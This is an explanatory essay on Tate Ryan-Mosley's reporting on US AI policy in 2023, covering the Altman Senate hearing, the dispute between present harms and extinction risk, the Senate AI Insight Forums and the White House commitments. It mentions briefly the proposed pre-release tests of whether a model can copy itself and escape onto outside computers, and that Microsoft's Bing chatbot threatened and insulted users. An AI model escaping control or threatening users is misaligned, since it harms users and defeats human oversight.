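# Tate Ryan-Mosley's coverage of US AI policy in 2023

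## The newsletter, the Altman hearing and the dispute over which risks matter, March to June 2023

In 2023, Tate Ryan-Mosley was senior tech policy reporter at MIT Technology Review and wrote The Technocrat, the magazine's weekly newsletter on technology policy. Issues opened with one main story, followed by shorter notes on what she was reading and had learned that week. She wrote in the first person, so her own judgements are usually easy to tell from those of the people she quoted. AI came up often that year because American politicians were trying to decide what, if anything, to do about ChatGPT and similar systems.

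OpenAI, a San Francisco company whose chief executive is Sam Altman, released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It runs on a large language model, which learns patterns from a great deal of text and answers by predicting one likely word after another. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, compared such models to a much larger and more complex version of a phone's autocomplete. A likely answer can still be false, and such errors are usually called hallucinations.

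In early 2023 the United States had no general law on AI and no national privacy law. Congress can pass a statute that creates a duty to test a product, a new agency or a right to sue. Federal agencies are more limited. They enforce laws Congress has already passed, such as those on discrimination and consumer fraud, and write rules under them. Those laws generally bind a company whether it relied on software or on a clerk. In April 2023 four agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, jointly warned that AI could "perpetuate unlawful bias". Ryan-Mosley cited the warning in her January 2024 review of the year, available as Government Technology's *Four Lessons from 2023 Point to Future of AI* (2024), and added that it was far from clear how anyone would monitor or prevent such outcomes.

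*An Early Guide To Policymaking On Generative AI* (2023) was Ryan-Mosley's first attempt to sort out the subject for policymakers. It appeared in late March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. Students and professors had been asking what to read about GPT-4, how much attention to pay to it, and what the advances meant for lawmakers. Ryan-Mosley spent several days reading, thinking and contacting experts before she answered. GPT-4 was the most prominent release so far, she wrote, but Google, Nvidia, Adobe and Baidu had all announced AI projects of their own. She added that the technology was not new, and thought its policy implications were "months if not years" from being understood. Yet only seven weeks later, a Senate panel met to hear what the rules should be.

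### The Senate hearing of May 16, 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the panel, the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened by playing a recording in which software trained on his floor speeches imitated his voice, reading words written by ChatGPT. Three witnesses then took the oath: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had long criticised the methods of contemporary AI. Nobody from a trade union or rights organisation testified, but several such groups and a member of the union at Google's parent company sent letters. Blumenthal entered these in the hearing record, which was published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.*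 (2024).

In his written statement, Altman proposed "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above a certain threshold of capabilities. He gave the fullest version of his proposal when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms in plain English. Under his plan, a new agency would license any effort above that threshold and could revoke the licence. Developers would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts, not just the company or the agency, would audit the results.

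Altman told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that the easiest way to set the threshold would be by the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but that he would rather base it on what a model can do. Asked for examples, he named the ability to change a person's beliefs or behaviour and to help create new biological agents. Start-ups, open-source developers and researchers working below the threshold would face lighter rules. He also wanted international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

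Marcus went further in some respects. He thought the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation for AI, and he wanted a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, before anyone released a system to 100 million people. He also wanted the agency to be able to recall products after release. Montgomery disagreed with both men. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology itself, and to build on existing regulators. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, she answered "I don't think so", and Graham said he could not understand how she could say that. Later, under gentler questioning from Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, she agreed that one could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

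Montgomery disagreed with Altman and Marcus over whether to pass new statutes or rely on existing powers, and senators raised objections to both positions. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, told Montgomery that the existing regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need, which she conceded. But Hawley doubted that a new agency would do better because, in his experience, industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. He suggested letting people who had been harmed sue the companies instead. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that companies would "run circles around" any agency without scientific expertise of its own.

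The hearing's friendly tone struck reporters. Kang (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman Urges A.I. Regulation in Senate Hearing*, recalled that lawmakers had rebuked Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos at earlier hearings, whereas Altman and the senators largely agreed. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not remember large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Booker called it "one of the best hearings I've had this Congress". Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

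Part of the explanation is regret, as several senators said that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time. Durbin blamed Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Altman offered the senators a second chance by asking for rules early and saying that he did not claim that law's protection.

The senators were critical at times. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not train its models on musicians' copyrighted work without consent. He expressed general support for creators but made no promise. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in her state, and it had made up an address to send voters to. Montgomery, who had declined to endorse a new agency, had the hardest few minutes of any witness.

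Regulation can also benefit the companies that ask for it. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tells senators he wants to see A.I. licensed*, thought that licensing might be good for the public and was "definitely good for OpenAI". Marcus said at the hearing that if the rules are burdensome enough, only big companies can meet them, and small competitors drop out. Altman raised the same danger and asked that the pressure fall on companies like his own. When he next testified before Congress, in May 2025, he stressed instead that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down, as Fortune (2025) reported.

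### What Altman said about existential threats

In a January 2024 piece that Government Technology reprinted, Ryan-Mosley wrote that Altman had dined privately with lawmakers and testified that the technology he was building might pose "existential threats" to humanity. In her view, this largely "set the tone" for the American conversation about AI.

Klar and Kagubare (2023), who wrote The Hill's technology newsletter, reported that Altman had been meeting key lawmakers privately in the months since ChatGPT's release. They also reported plans for a dinner that week with House members of both parties, hosted by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Mike Johnson. At the hearing, Blumenthal mentioned his own private conversations with Altman and Booker referred to an earlier meeting, so some of the warmth in the room predated the hearing.

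Her account of the testimony needs correcting. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, and Altman did not name extinction as a danger in the hearing. Blumenthal raised it by reading out an old sentence of Altman's, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus said that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Given another chance, Altman said he feared that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world" in many different ways.

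The Decoder noted the vagueness and pointed out that Altman had named human extinction as the worst case in an interview earlier that year. His written testimony does not mention extinction either.

Altman came closest in his answer to Kennedy, who had asked the witnesses to assume that some "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone. Altman tied his proposed tests for self-copying models to that assumption. But near the end he said it was appropriate that most of the hearing had been about current risks, and asked only that Congress also make time for the dangers of more capable systems. A few minutes earlier, Marcus had said more bluntly that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk."

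Ryan-Mosley probably conflated the hearing with the weeks that followed. At the end of May, a large group of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and by June she was listing Altman among the prominent people who called for urgent action on existential risk. Her remark about tone is still true in a narrower sense. The hearing did not make extinction the main subject in Congress, but it did set a pattern in which lawmakers invited the heads of AI companies to help them write the rules. She later criticised this pattern when it recurred in the AI Insight Forums, the Senate's closed meetings that autumn.

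### RightsCon and the charge of distraction

Ryan-Mosley addressed the argument about risks directly on June 9, in an issue of The Technocrat headed *It's time to talk about the real AI risks* (2023). The issue was prompted by RightsCon, the largest digital rights conference, which was being held in person again, in Costa Rica, after several years online. She was recovering from an illness and followed a number of sessions remotely. Most of the speakers she quoted came from civil society, which includes rights organisations, unions and independent researchers. She was surprised by how much their conversations differed from the warnings she had been reading from Silicon Valley.

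In the opening session, Kent Walker of Google argued with Urvashi Aneja, the founder of the Digital Futures Lab, and Gideon Lichfield, the top editor of Wired and formerly of Ryan-Mosley's magazine. Lichfield said that everyone was "jumping into the void holding our noses" because Google and Microsoft were trying to beat each other. Walker replied that AI could bring social benefits, for example in drug discovery, and restated Google's commitment to human rights.

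Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who says Google fired her for raising concerns about large language models, criticized the talk of extinction the next day. She said it was a mistake to ascribe agency to a tool, and called doing so "a diversion tactic" by the same people who had put billions of dollars into AI companies. She was scathing about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had recently left Google, saying he had compared GPT-4 to a butterfly a few months earlier and now called it an existential risk.

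Frederike Kaltheuner, who directed work on technology at Human Rights Watch, objected on other grounds. She wanted people to start from AI's known risks, and asked "Whose extinction?" Because long-marginalised people were already suffering harm, she found the concern for humanity's future "a bit cynical". She was especially worried that companies would use chatbots for mental health therapy, which she thought the technology was unfit to provide. Marcus had raised the same worry before the Senate.

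Ryan-Mosley then gave her own list of what she called clear, well-documented harms. These are present harms, damage from AI already in use:

- Misinformation. Recommendation algorithms on Instagram, Twitter and YouTube favour extreme and emotional content whether or not it is accurate, and language models add convincing falsehoods of their own.
- Bias. Developers tend to train models on biased data, and the results can deepen existing inequality. She mentioned algorithms that discriminate when they score people's risk of welfare fraud, and facial recognition that is less accurate on darker-skinned women than on white men.
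- Loss of privacy. Training takes huge amounts of data, which companies often scrape from the web or buy, and the makers of ChatGPT and of Google's Bard had disclosed little about theirs.

From Gebru she added the environmental cost of the computing power and the trauma of low-paid workers who screened ChatGPT's output.

The list is sound, but much of its best-documented evidence concerns welfare scoring, facial recognition and social media feeds, which were all in wide use before ChatGPT and work differently from a chatbot. Altman had partly conceded the privacy point in May, when he told the Senate that OpenAI's training data may include personal information from the public internet and that the company tried to remove it where feasible.

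Her position was milder than Gebru's. She called it concerning that companies were deploying language models rapidly without assessing the risks, disclosing their training data or, it seemed, thinking much about misuse. She reported that several speakers blamed the rush on the pursuit of profit and said nothing about the technology made it inevitable. She did not herself say that the warnings of extinction were insincere, but the headline is one-sided and nobody in the issue defends those warnings. Further down, she noted that OpenAI might want regulation for its chatbot but in the meantime also wanted to sell it to the US government.

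Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, shared her view. The day before the Altman hearing, they had urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to present problems.

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan answered the general charge in August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). They had helped draft the one-sentence statement on extinction and gather signatures for it, and they pointed out that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry. That weakens Gebru's argument from motive, at least as a claim about everyone who gives such warnings. Brauner and Chan's main argument was that present harms and extinction risk share root causes.

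One cause of harm is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. Brauner and Chan described a health system whose algorithm used past spending to estimate patients' need for care. Because institutions had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. The other cause is competition with little accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which went on to threaten and insult users. The Dutch tax authority, seeking efficiency, used AI-made risk profiles that led it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan expected both causes to do far more damage once AI systems could plan and persuade better than people, which many researchers thought might happen within two decades. To serve both camps, they proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control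 of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the two concerns exclude each other. It is a weaker answer to Kaltheuner, whose complaint was about who gets attention first. A legislature still has to decide how to divide its time between risks that share causes, and Brauner and Chan themselves granted that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. The reply also does not settle Gebru's point about agency, though the sides were closer on that than they sounded. Altman had told the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and the signatories were worried about what might come after it.

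At the May hearing, talk of extinction did not draw attention away from present harms. The senators asked about jobs, elections, copyright, privacy and children, which overlapped a good deal with Ryan-Mosley's list. The charge of distraction has more force against the licensing scheme Altman proposed. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, brought up a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest and asked what sort of licensing could deal with such things. Altman recommended labels for generated images, and said the licence was for far more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time. If Congress had passed only his licensing scheme, it would have left the harms on Ryan-Mosley's list unaddressed. When a senator asked about the perils of a new agency, Montgomery gave a similar warning that companies might escape responsibility for the harm they were already causing.

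## Schumer's plan for Congress and the closed AI forums, June to September 2023

On June 21, five weeks after the Altman hearing, Chuck Schumer of New York set out how he wanted Congress to legislate on AI. As Senate majority leader, he decided which bills reached the floor. He spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a national security think tank in Washington, which published the transcript (CSIS, 2023). His plan, which he called the SAFE Innovation framework, was a list of priorities rather than a bill. SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations and explainability.

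Security meant keeping AI from foreign adversaries and criminals, and protecting workers whose jobs it might replace. Accountability covered companies that track children, biased hiring and the use of artists' work without payment. The foundations were those of democracy, especially elections. Explainability meant that a user should be able to find out, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer rather than another. Schumer thought this might be the hardest of the four problems, since even experts often cannot explain a model's output. He ruled out forcing companies to reveal their algorithms and asked the companies and outside experts to lead the search for a solution.

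He also proposed a new procedure, a series of AI Insight Forums at which experts would debate one subject at a time and do "years of work in a matter of months". In an ordinary hearing, senators take turns asking questions for five minutes each, and Schumer feared that AI would have changed by the time they acted. Under his plan, committees would still hold hearings and would write the bills, although Albergotti (2023), in *Schumer push marks the summer of AI regulation*, reported that the forums would replace hearings. Schumer was to run the forums with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

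### Three themes in the June 30 issue

Ryan-Mosley covered the plan in her June 30 issue and identified three themes. One was protecting innovation, which Schumer had called the "North Star" of his framework. She therefore expected regulators to ask the chief executives of technology companies how they would like to be regulated.

The R Street Institute's *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking*, written from a free-market point of view, read the same speech differently, as a sign that a lot of regulation might be coming. Both readings have some support. Schumer did want rules, because he argued that innovation would stall if people did not think it was safe. But he had already handed companies much of the work on explainability, the priority he considered hardest, which fits Ryan-Mosley's prediction well.

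Her second theme was "democratic values", a phrase she read as a way to set American AI apart from China's. Schumer had warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead of us" and write the rules for AI, but he spent longer on threats at home, such as fake footage of candidates and chatbots that target millions of voters. He gave China more prominence later, mentioning it eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words at the last forum, in December.

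The third theme was whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. The law protects platforms because other people write the posts. A chatbot's answer does not fit that reasoning well, because the company's own model generates the text in response to a user's question, although it draws on patterns in other people's writing. Ryan-Mosley treated the matter as unresolved.

Hawley and Blumenthal, who had led the May hearing, wanted to settle the question with their No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Reason's *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* quoted a description of the key clause, which would remove immunity in civil claims and criminal prosecutions over generative AI. The magazine opposed the bill, arguing that the senators would not try to remove the protection unless companies already had it. It also quoted a warning that independent developers could not cope with the lawsuits. The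 first argument is weak, since legislators often write a bill because the existing law is unclear. The second concern is real, and the lawsuits would burden small developers most.

The question came up again at the sixth forum, in November. Miller (2023) reported in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, a running record for the news site Tech Policy Press, that many guests thought the law should not apply to generative AI. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project argued that generative AI creates content rather than merely hosting it. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation compared it to a search engine, which also answers a user's query with material from elsewhere. His think tank wanted Congress to amend the law so that liability would not discourage innovation.

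In Ryan-Mosley's issue, Alex Engler, an AI policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, also pointed out that federal agencies were already acting. This was a useful correction to Schumer's remark that Congress was in many ways "starting from scratch", which was fair about AI statutes but not about government as a whole. Two weeks after the issue, the public learned that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. After the first forum, the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* made the same point as Engler and urged senators to concentrate on enforcing existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and competition.

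### The first forum and the interview with Deborah Raji

Ryan-Mosley previewed the first forum on September 11, two days before it took place. She counted 22 invitees, most of them executives. The exceptions included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a fellow at Mozilla who studied how to audit algorithms. Ryan-Mosley suggested that such a list might reassure the industry, and her June prediction had come close to being literally true.

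The official guest list is longer. The four senators, as the Senate AI Working Group, published it in May 2024 with their roadmap for legislation. It has 31 names for that day, partly because several organisations sent more than one person. Nineteen came from companies and trade associations, counting Bill Gates as Microsoft. Ten came from unions, civil rights groups, and research and other non-profits, including Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild. The other two were Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and a colleague from the policy group he chaired. The exceptions were therefore more numerous than the preview implied, but still a minority.

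Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) described a plan for at least six hours of talks, with Schumer and his three co-hosts guiding the questions in the morning. Other senators could listen but not speak or ask questions. More than 65 senators still attended. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" and asked why even the press had to stay outside.

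This made Ryan-Mosley's September 25 interview with Raji more valuable than an ordinary reaction piece, since Raji had attended the forum and did not represent an AI company. Raji saw the day more as an effort to rally senators than as a policy debate, and other accounts support her. When Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI, every guest raised a hand, but doing so didn't commit them to anything. Guests still disagreed about whether Congress should create a new agency or rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The German Marshall Fund thought the executives' prepared remarks were of limited use to lawmakers who needed to ask basic questions without looking uninformed.

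Raji told Ryan-Mosley that she had found herself fact-checking companies' claims, and described an in-person exchange in which she challenged Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and X. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin also described criticising Meta's language model in front of Mark Zuckerberg.

Raji also reported tension over audits, her own field. An audit can check a system for errors, bias or security flaws, but its value depends on who carries it out. A company that audits itself chooses the tests and decides what to publish. Outsiders have no such conflict of interest, but they need access to the system that only the company can give. Altman had endorsed independent audits in May, but questions remained, including who would choose the auditors and what they would be allowed to see.

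Raji was more forgiving of the guest list than many critics were. She thought famous executives were a way to get senators to attend, and attendance at the later forums suggests she was right. The second forum, with fewer celebrities, attracted much less attention. On November 8, when there were two forums, Miller listed 11 senators who attended part of at least one. Two senators besides the hosts came to the eighth forum and five to the ninth. However, industry was most heavily represented at the session that most senators attended, so many of them missed the broader groups that followed.

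Wiley gave another inside account in a podcast interview, *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference* (Haddad, 2023), which presents her as one of only four advocates among the guests. According to the programme's summary, senators disagreed about which parts of AI to legislate on but told the executives that they had trouble trusting private industry.

Raji also said extreme risks had come up less than she had expected. This is consistent with Miller's list of topics from that day, which included elections and deepfakes, high-risk uses, jobs, national security and privacy. Schumer left "doomsday scenarios" to the eighth forum, on December 6. He began it by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe, and a matching figure for hope.

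Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. If Russell was right, many people with money in AI were playing down the danger at this forum, which complicates the charge Ryan-Mosley had reported from RightsCon that the industry talks about extinction to distract from present harms.

### Industry and civil society across the nine forums

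Critics of the forums complained that industry had too many seats and too much influence. The first complaint is easier to test. By Miller's count, around 60 percent of the guests at the first forum were prominent figures from technology companies. After six forums, she had counted 108 guests, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Her civil society group included think tanks as different as the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation. Thirteen of the 127 guests at the first seven forums came from unions.

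Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), a critical report from a coalition of civil society groups, put the technology industry's share of attendees at 41 percent across all nine forums. Miller's figures give the same share after six forums, and the coalition cited her tracker. The official list supports a similar figure. Of its 174 entries, which include a few people twice, 42 to 47 percent are for people who worked for companies, investors or trade associations, depending on how consultants and a few others are classified. The share was about 60 percent at the first forum and about 40 percent across the other eight.

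Ryan-Mosley's criticism was therefore accurate for the meeting she previewed, but it would be too harsh for the whole series. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, was similarly unhappy with the balance of the first, which was probably the most visible, but glad that the later ones had more diverse voices.

The balance of guests also depended on the subject. At the workforce forum, five of the 15 guests represented unions and four represented companies. The union representatives asked for specific protections. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United wanted to require employers to show that a technology was safe and fair, and Claude Cummings Jr. of the Communications Workers of America wanted workers to be able to appeal an AI system's decision to a human.

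The national security forum was far more lopsided. Of its 21 guests, two represented civil liberties groups and one represented a union, while contractors such as Palantir and Anduril sent their chief executives. Matthew Biggs, the union's president, objected when technology companies asked the government to "make big bets on AI" with public money. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that agencies were rushing to use AI before enforceable safeguards existed.

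Influence at the forums is harder to measure than attendance. Several people told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of speaking time at the fourth forum, which allowed two hours for 16 guests. Dominique Harrison, who worked on racial equity, said she had no chance to speak again about discrimination in banking. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, wanted more discussion of data and consent, and hoped for rules that protected individuals, not just corporations. Counting guests by employer is a crude test of industry influence because some guests from companies, including Mitchell, were critics of the industry.

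The companies could also reach lawmakers through lobbying, so they needed the forum seats less than the unions did. The Friends of the Earth report put federal lobbying spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2023 at about $64 million.

Open hearings might not have produced a better mix of speakers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's public hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, sorts the witnesses by background in an appendix. It lists Altman, Montgomery, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft under the technology industry, and places the academic Yoshua Bengio partly in that group. Opening the forums would, however, have let the public hear the arguments. The senators later linked to written statements from most guests at the other eight forums, but to none from the first.

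### The roadmap of May 2024

On May 15, 2024, the four senators published the result, the 31-page *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023 Schumer had promised to work hard for comprehensive legislation, but shortly before the roadmap came out he said that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024). Committees would turn the senators' suggestions into separate bills.

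The senators' most definite proposal was for the government to raise spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. They took the figure from the National Security Commission on AI, which had recommended $8 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. According to the senators' summary, everyone at the second forum, on innovation, had agreed that spending should at least match those levels. The money would pay for research, chip design, shared computing resources for academics, and testing at NIST and its new AI Safety Institute. Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported Schumer as saying that a similar amount could go to defence.

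The language on regulation was much looser. The senators supported a strong federal privacy law and wanted existing consumer and civil rights law to apply to AI. Beyond that, they mostly asked committees to "consider" or "explore" measures such as a ban on AI for social scoring, transparency rules, and new standards of liability for developers. They supported work on common standards for audits, the subject of the tension Raji described. They also asked committees to define when testing before release should be compulsory, but did not propose any such requirement themselves. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer’s AI Roadmap* criticized the senators for also leaving open who would be liable for content made with AI, the issue Ryan-Mosley had raised in her discussion of Section 230.

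Fortune (2024) wrote that the senators had "punted" on regulation. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions to the report, and those from civil society were mostly hostile. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on President Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and had attended the second forum, thought a year of closed-door work had removed corporate accountability and protection for basic rights from the result. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums a "stalling tactic". Spencer Overton, a law professor, found the word "bias" only three times in the report, including twice in the appendix.

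Kak and Myers West's charge is hard to prove, because nobody knows whether the Senate would have passed anything sooner without the forums. The complaint about substance is stronger, because the roadmap includes a spending figure for innovation but no comparable commitment on present harms, even though guests had brought detailed proposals. At the fifth forum, for example, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had asked for mandatory testing before and after companies deploy an AI system.

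Schumer called the roadmap balanced, and others defended it too. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, who had attended the first forum, praised the roadmap. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation thought it would help the United States avoid what she saw as Europe's mistake of regulating before investing. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, was pleased to find no scaremongering and no call for a single federal AI agency. The support from industry suggests that companies saw little to fear in the proposals, though it does not show that the proposals were bad.

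The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave a more independent defence of the plan, even though he worries about existential risk and the plan aimed to speed AI up. In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, he noted that existential risk had taken up at most part of the final two forums. Yet he thought the spending was rather good by government standards, particularly the money for NIST, whose safety work was badly short of funds. He complained that the senators had not said how much would go to each item, so chip makers might get most of the money. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center liked much of the package but, by contrast, thought the senators had given too much weight to apocalyptic risks, for instance by suggesting that the government might classify some powerful AI systems as it does nuclear secrets.

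Chris Lewis, who heads the advocacy group Public Knowledge and attended the sixth forum, valued the forums mainly for what senators had learned. He thought senators needed basic knowledge to avoid mistakes. He welcomed their support for a privacy law, but found too little on competition and no plan for lasting oversight. Raji similarly saw the first forum as a way to get senators involved, and the best argument for the forums is probably that they informed and engaged senators.

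## The White House commitments and the executive order, July to October 2023

On July 21, 2023, while Schumer prepared his forums, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Officials were already drafting the executive order that Biden signed in October.

### What the seven companies promised

*White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the privacy group EPIC, lists what the companies promised. They agreed to test their systems before release, share information about risks, and spend money on cybersecurity. They also agreed to help outsiders report flaws, tell users when sound or images came from AI, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to study social risks such as bias and to use AI on large problems such as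 disease and climate change.

The testing would mostly be red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction, explained in *AI Safety Newsletter #16* that models often develop unexpected abilities during training, so someone has to look for the dangerous ones.

In August, leading AI companies let the public try red-teaming at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. According to the White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), thousands of people took part, including some from community organisations and 16 community colleges. Red-teaming can find flaws in a model but cannot prove that it has none. Axios later reported that some security experts thought policymakers and companies were relying on red-teaming too heavily.

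A company that broke its promises faced no penalty under the agreement. The Center for AI Safety, which supported the commitments as a step towards binding law, also noted that they applied only to future models more powerful than those already available. They did not cover the chatbots people were using that summer. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, mentioned third-party oversight, but the companies had not agreed on who would provide it.

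Melissa Heikkilä, who covered AI for Ryan-Mosley's magazine, asked the companies a year later what they had done. In *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), she reported better red-teaming and progress on watermarks, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI*, AI policy specialist Merve Hickok saw good practices in the companies' work on their own products but far too little protection of people's rights. A separate check, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, called adherence "patchy". The companies seem to have done best on work they could do alone, without giving outsiders much power over them.

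### Ryan-Mosley on labelling AI content

Within days, in late July 2023, Ryan-Mosley wrote about the labelling promise in an article, *Cryptography may offer a solution to the massive AI-labeling problem*, and a companion issue of The Technocrat, *The race to find a better way to label AI*. She did not assess the commitments as a whole in either piece. She thought the request for labels was reasonable but not easy to meet.

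One method is detection, in which software examines a finished text or picture and estimates whether AI made it. OpenAI had withdrawn its detector that week because it made many mistakes. Another method is watermarking, in which a developer hides a signal in the content for a matching detector to find.

Her main subject was C2PA, a free technical standard for recording where an image, video or sound recording came from. Adobe, Arm, Intel, Microsoft and the verification company Truepic founded the project in 2021. A camera can attach a record to a photograph, and editing software such as Photoshop can add what it changed. A social media site that uses the standard can then show viewers this history. The record includes hashes, codes computed from the content. If someone alters the picture, the codes no longer match, so viewers can tell.

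Membership had risen 56 percent in six months, but the largest social media platforms had not adopted the standard, and Twitter had dropped out after Musk bought it. The standard did not yet cover text. Siwei Lyu, a professor at the University at Buffalo, told her that the lack of binding force left loopholes. People who want to deceive others can leave the label off.

Ryan-Mosley herself questioned how much labels can achieve. A record of a picture's origin does not show whether its message is true, and platforms still have to decide what to leave up. She recalled that Facebook had labelled more than 180 million posts as misinformation before the 2020 election and that considerable problems remained. In the same issue she recommended an article in which Vittoria Elliott reported that experts wanted the White House to do more than push voluntary agreements. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy,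 Identity and Trust in C2PA* later described adoption as accelerating, which helps with the shortage of members but not with people who choose not to label.

### The October article and the text of the order

Biden signed the executive order on October 30. In *Three things to know about the White House's executive order on AI*, Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä wrote that the order advanced voluntary requirements the White House had set "back in August". The month is wrong. The White House set the requirements on July 21, and eight more companies signed up in September. Williams (2023) repeated the mistake when introducing the article in the magazine's daily newsletter.

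The two reporters were sceptical about labelling. NAB Amplify, a site for the broadcasting industry, quoted their view that watermarks were "still very much works in progress" and that nobody had a fully reliable way to label text. In a November issue of The Technocrat, *The Inside Scoop on Watermarking and Content Authentication*, Ryan-Mosley called the White House's support for these tools a big bet. Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland told her that false results were so common that watermarks gave "basically zero information". He worried that an adversary could put a hidden White House watermark on a fake message. He had not studied authentication methods such as C2PA.

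In the November issue she also pointed out that the order did not require companies or agencies to use the tools. She was right, but she quoted a line from the White House's fact sheet, which said that federal agencies "will use these tools", as if it were a key part of the order. In section 4.5, Biden gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on the available methods and another 180 to write guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 more to advise agencies on labelling their own content. The last deadline fell in June 2025, five months after Biden left office.

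In *White House AI Executive Order Takes On Complexity of Content Integrity Issues*, DiResta and Willner (2023) supported watermarking but thought the administration had put too much weight on technical solutions. Many of the worst images, including sexual images of children, come from open-source models whose users can leave watermarks out. People who learn to rely on watermarks may also mistake an unmarked fake for a real picture.

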